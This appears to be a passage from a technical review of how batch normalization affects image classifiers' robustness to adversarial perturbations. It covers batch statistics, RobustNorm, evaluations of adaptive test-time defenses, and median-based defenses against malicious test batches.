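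Xie and Yuille attribute the gain to consistency between training and testing. But the switch also removes the noise in the batch statistics during the last ten epochs, which could help or hurt by itself, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Batch normalization's mode during the weight update seems to matter more for robustness than its mode during the attack, although the evidence on weight updates comes from ImageNet and the evidence on attacks from CIFAR-10.

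### Statistics from the test batch

A classifier is usually deployed in inference mode, so an attack at test time should use that mode too. An attack in training mode targets a different function from the one deployed. In standard software, it also updates the running statistics, which changes the network being tested.

Awais and colleagues questioned whether the classifier itself should use stored statistics, because they blamed BN's vulnerability on applying statistics from clean images to attacked ones. They tested this on ordinarily trained networks. They normalized each attacked batch of 128 images with its own mean and variance and left the learned parameters unchanged. The table shows accuracy with stored statistics, then with batch statistics. The attack is the basic iterative method, which resembles PGD but starts from the clean image. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

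| Data | Limit | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 7.7% → 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.06 | 93.7% → 93.6% | 1.5% → 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1% → 87.2% | 23.1% → 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9% → 58.7% | 7.3% → 18.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7% → 63.5% | 4.0% → 18.0% |

The gains were large on all five datasets, although accuracy on clean images fell on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gains were smaller in networks designed without BN. For example, a 16-layer VGG with added BN layers went from 53.7% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10.

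If stale running statistics explain the gain from using batch statistics, adversarial training should shrink that gain, because the running statistics then come partly from adversarial images. Awais and colleagues report a smaller gain on CIFAR-10, where batch statistics improved robust accuracy by 102% after ordinary training and by 31% after adversarial training. But these are relative gains, and adversarial training raises the starting accuracy, so the gain in percentage points may not have shrunk. For example, a 102% gain on a starting accuracy of 10% and a 31% gain on 33% would each add about 10 percentage points.

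The comparison with other layers fits the hypothesis less well. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, a network with layer normalization kept 30.1% accuracy, one with no normalization 29.0% and one with Fixup 37.1%. None of these networks uses running statistics. If stale running statistics were BN's only problem, switching to batch statistics should have brought BN to about the same accuracy as the others, but it reached 46.7%. Either batch statistics give some protection of their own, or they weakened the attack.

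The second possibility is hard to rule out because Awais and colleagues don't say which statistics the attack used. If the attack used the stored statistics, they made the images for one network and tested them on another, and some of the gain would come from that mismatch. Other results suggest that the mismatch could matter a great deal. Walter and colleagues' ordinary ResNet had almost no robustness when it used statistics from adversarial images, although their perturbation limit was larger (8/255 compared with about 5/255). The clean branch of Zhang and colleagues' dual BN also had almost no robustness with such statistics.

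### RobustNorm

Batch statistics are impractical when test images arrive a few at a time. With small test batches, the accuracy of BN fell toward zero. Awais and colleagues therefore designed a replacement, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the channel's range instead of its standard deviation:

y = (x − μ) / (max − min)^p

Here μ, max and min are the mean, largest and smallest activations in the batch. They set p to 0.2 because training converged fastest at that value, although some other values gave better robustness. They chose the range because it restrains large activations without having to estimate the distribution, and because earlier work had linked robustness to removing outliers.

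With p = 0.2, RobustNorm rescales channels far less than BN. If one channel varies 100 times less than another, BN amplifies it 100 times more, so that both end up with the same spread. RobustNorm amplifies it only about 2.5 times more, since 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5. Most of the difference in scale remains, so RobustNorm is closer to a layer that only subtracts the mean.

The table gives accuracy under the basic iterative method. The last column is for a version that uses the stored mean, which worked better with small batches.

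| Data and network | BN | RobustNorm | RobustNorm, stored mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-38 | 18.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 24.3% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 61.8% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 50.2% | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4.0% | 19.8% | 17.7% |

On ImageNet, RobustNorm is less than two points ahead of plain BN with batch statistics, so nearly all of its advantage there could come from the choice of statistics. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-10, where the 38-layer ResNet scored 52.5% with BN and batch statistics and 71.2% with RobustNorm. RobustNorm's weaker amplification of low-variance channels might explain the difference. That benefit would be more durable than the one from batch statistics, because an attacker can't get around it just by knowing about it.

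There are reasons to distrust these figures, however. The ResNet-38's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was only 29.2%, up from 12.7% with BN. All the attacks used gradients, so the tests can't rule out gradient masking. A 20-layer ResNet with RobustNorm also kept some accuracy at perturbation limits above 0.05 (about 13/255), where one with BN had none. Robustness to perturbations that large is rare without adversarial training.

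*Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), the journal version of this work, still gives inaccurate statistics as the explanation and describes RobustNorm as a first step toward a solution.

### Attacking through the batch

An attacker who knows that a classifier uses batch statistics can compute PGD gradients through them, because the mean and variance are smooth functions of the images. This is the same calculation as in a training-mode attack on ordinary BN.

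Subtracting the batch mean removes a shift only if every image in the batch shares it. If an attack on four images raises a channel's activations by 0.5 in two of them and lowers them by 0.5 in the other two, the mean stays the same, so normalization preserves the changes apart from a small effect on the variance. Such a pattern gives PGD an advantage over a shared shift only when it attacks through the batch statistics rather than stored ones.

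The protection also depends on how many images in the batch are adversarial. Awais and colleagues attacked whole batches, so the statistics reflected the attack. If only one image in a batch of 128 is adversarial, the batch mean moves by 1/128 of the shift in that image's activations. The layer then normalizes the image with almost entirely clean statistics, much like the stored ones. A fair test would therefore report robust accuracy both for one attacked image and for a fully attacked batch, with the attack computing gradients through the batch statistics in each case.

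Nobody seems to have published such a test of RobustNorm or of re-estimated statistics alone. The closest evidence comes from other defenses that change something at test time. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, examined DENT, which adjusts BN's affine parameters on the test images to make the network's predictions more confident. Its designers had reported gains of more than 20 points under AutoAttack. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the results at ε = 8/255 were:

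| Defense and attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No DENT, AutoAttack | 58.0% |
| DENT, AutoAttack run on the adapting network | 78.8% |
| DENT, AutoAttack images made on the fixed network | 64.4% |
| DENT, PGD images made on the fixed network | 59.5% |
| DENT, strongest attack | 59.3% |

The strongest attack makes a set of adversarial images, lets DENT adapt to them, attacks the adapted network, and repeats. Plain PGD did almost as well when Chen and colleagues used it to find images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, because a small adjustment to the network is less likely to correct those mistakes. With batches in their natural order, DENT's advantage over the fixed network ranged from −0.6 to 2.4 points across seven adversarially trained networks. When the attacker could also choose the order in which images reached the defense, DENT failed completely.

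Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, had similar results with nine other defenses. Five started from a network that was already robust, but none improved on it and four made it worse. One of those four uses other images in the batch to clean up each input. Its designers had reported 63.8% robust accuracy, but the team measured 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the network alone. Croce and colleagues had to use smaller batches than the designers, which may have weakened the defense.

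They also describe a problem with making attacks on one version of a network and testing them on another. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. It fails often on a robust network, so many of the "adversarial" images in the test are clean. For one defense, this inflated robust accuracy to 60.9%, compared with 52.2% when they kept the failed perturbations. Running AutoAttack with stored statistics and then classifying the results with batch statistics would cause the same problem.

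Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defense with gradients where possible, and adding transferred and gradient-free attacks as checks. Gradient attacks are easy to run through BN statistics because computing a mean and a variance does not block or distort gradients, unlike the long optimizations in many of the nine defenses they evaluated.

### Where re-estimated statistics do help

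Re-estimation has a much better record with natural changes in images. Nado and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for test images distributed differently from the training set, and it has since become a standard part of test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts to unlabeled test data. Wu, Jia and colleagues write in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) that adapted networks usually outperform fixed ones on such images.

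Batch statistics can correct for a loss of contrast. Suppose a channel has mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on normal pictures, and poor lighting halves both. With the stored statistics, the normalized activations have mean −0.25 and standard deviation 0.5, unlike the inputs the next layer was trained on. With batch statistics, they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in training. This correction works because the lighting affects every picture in a similar way and doesn't depend on the network. An adversary, however, can perturb each picture differently and choose perturbations that still work after the correction.

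There is a price when the images haven't changed. On clean CIFAR-100 pictures, batch statistics cost Awais and colleagues' network ten points.

### Malicious images in the batch

Batch statistics also create a risk that doesn't exist in inference mode, where each prediction depends on one image. Wu and colleagues showed that someone who controls a few images in a test batch can change the predictions for the others without altering them. On ImageNet-C, with 5% of the batch malicious, they could make the network assign a wrong label of their choice to a target image more than 92% of the time. They could also lower accuracy on the whole batch, or affect only the target image. The attack worked even when the malicious images had to look normal enough to pass human inspection.

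This attacker knows the network's weights and can see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider. An outsider could add images to a batch if a service processes many users' pictures together, but wouldn't normally see the weights or the other users' pictures, so the success rates are best read as a worst case. But the attacker doesn't need access to the training data, and usually doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses.

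Adaptation methods that process one image at a time avoid the problem, though they usually perform worse. Wu and colleagues found that starting from an adversarially trained network helped, as did blending the batch statistics with the stored ones. Blending limits the influence of malicious images, but it also corrects less for changed conditions.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. One extreme value can move the mean any distance, but the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as they are in the majority. If the activations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the mean rises from 3 to 102 while the median stays at 3.

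The method needs no retraining, and it improved robustness in every comparison across three sets of corrupted images, seven adaptation methods and four attack scenarios. It reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Filtering out suspicious images was less effective. Some adaptation methods ignore images with low-confidence predictions, but the malicious images tended to get high-confidence ones. In batches that were 20% malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were still malicious.

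The median protects only the centering step of normalization. Park and colleagues still compute the variance as an average of squared distances, now measured from the median, so one extreme value can inflate it. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 222, which squeezes the four benign activations to within 0.01 of zero. Real images can't produce arbitrarily large activations, so the damage would normally be smaller. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which would stay at 1 in this example. This defended strongly against attacks but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.
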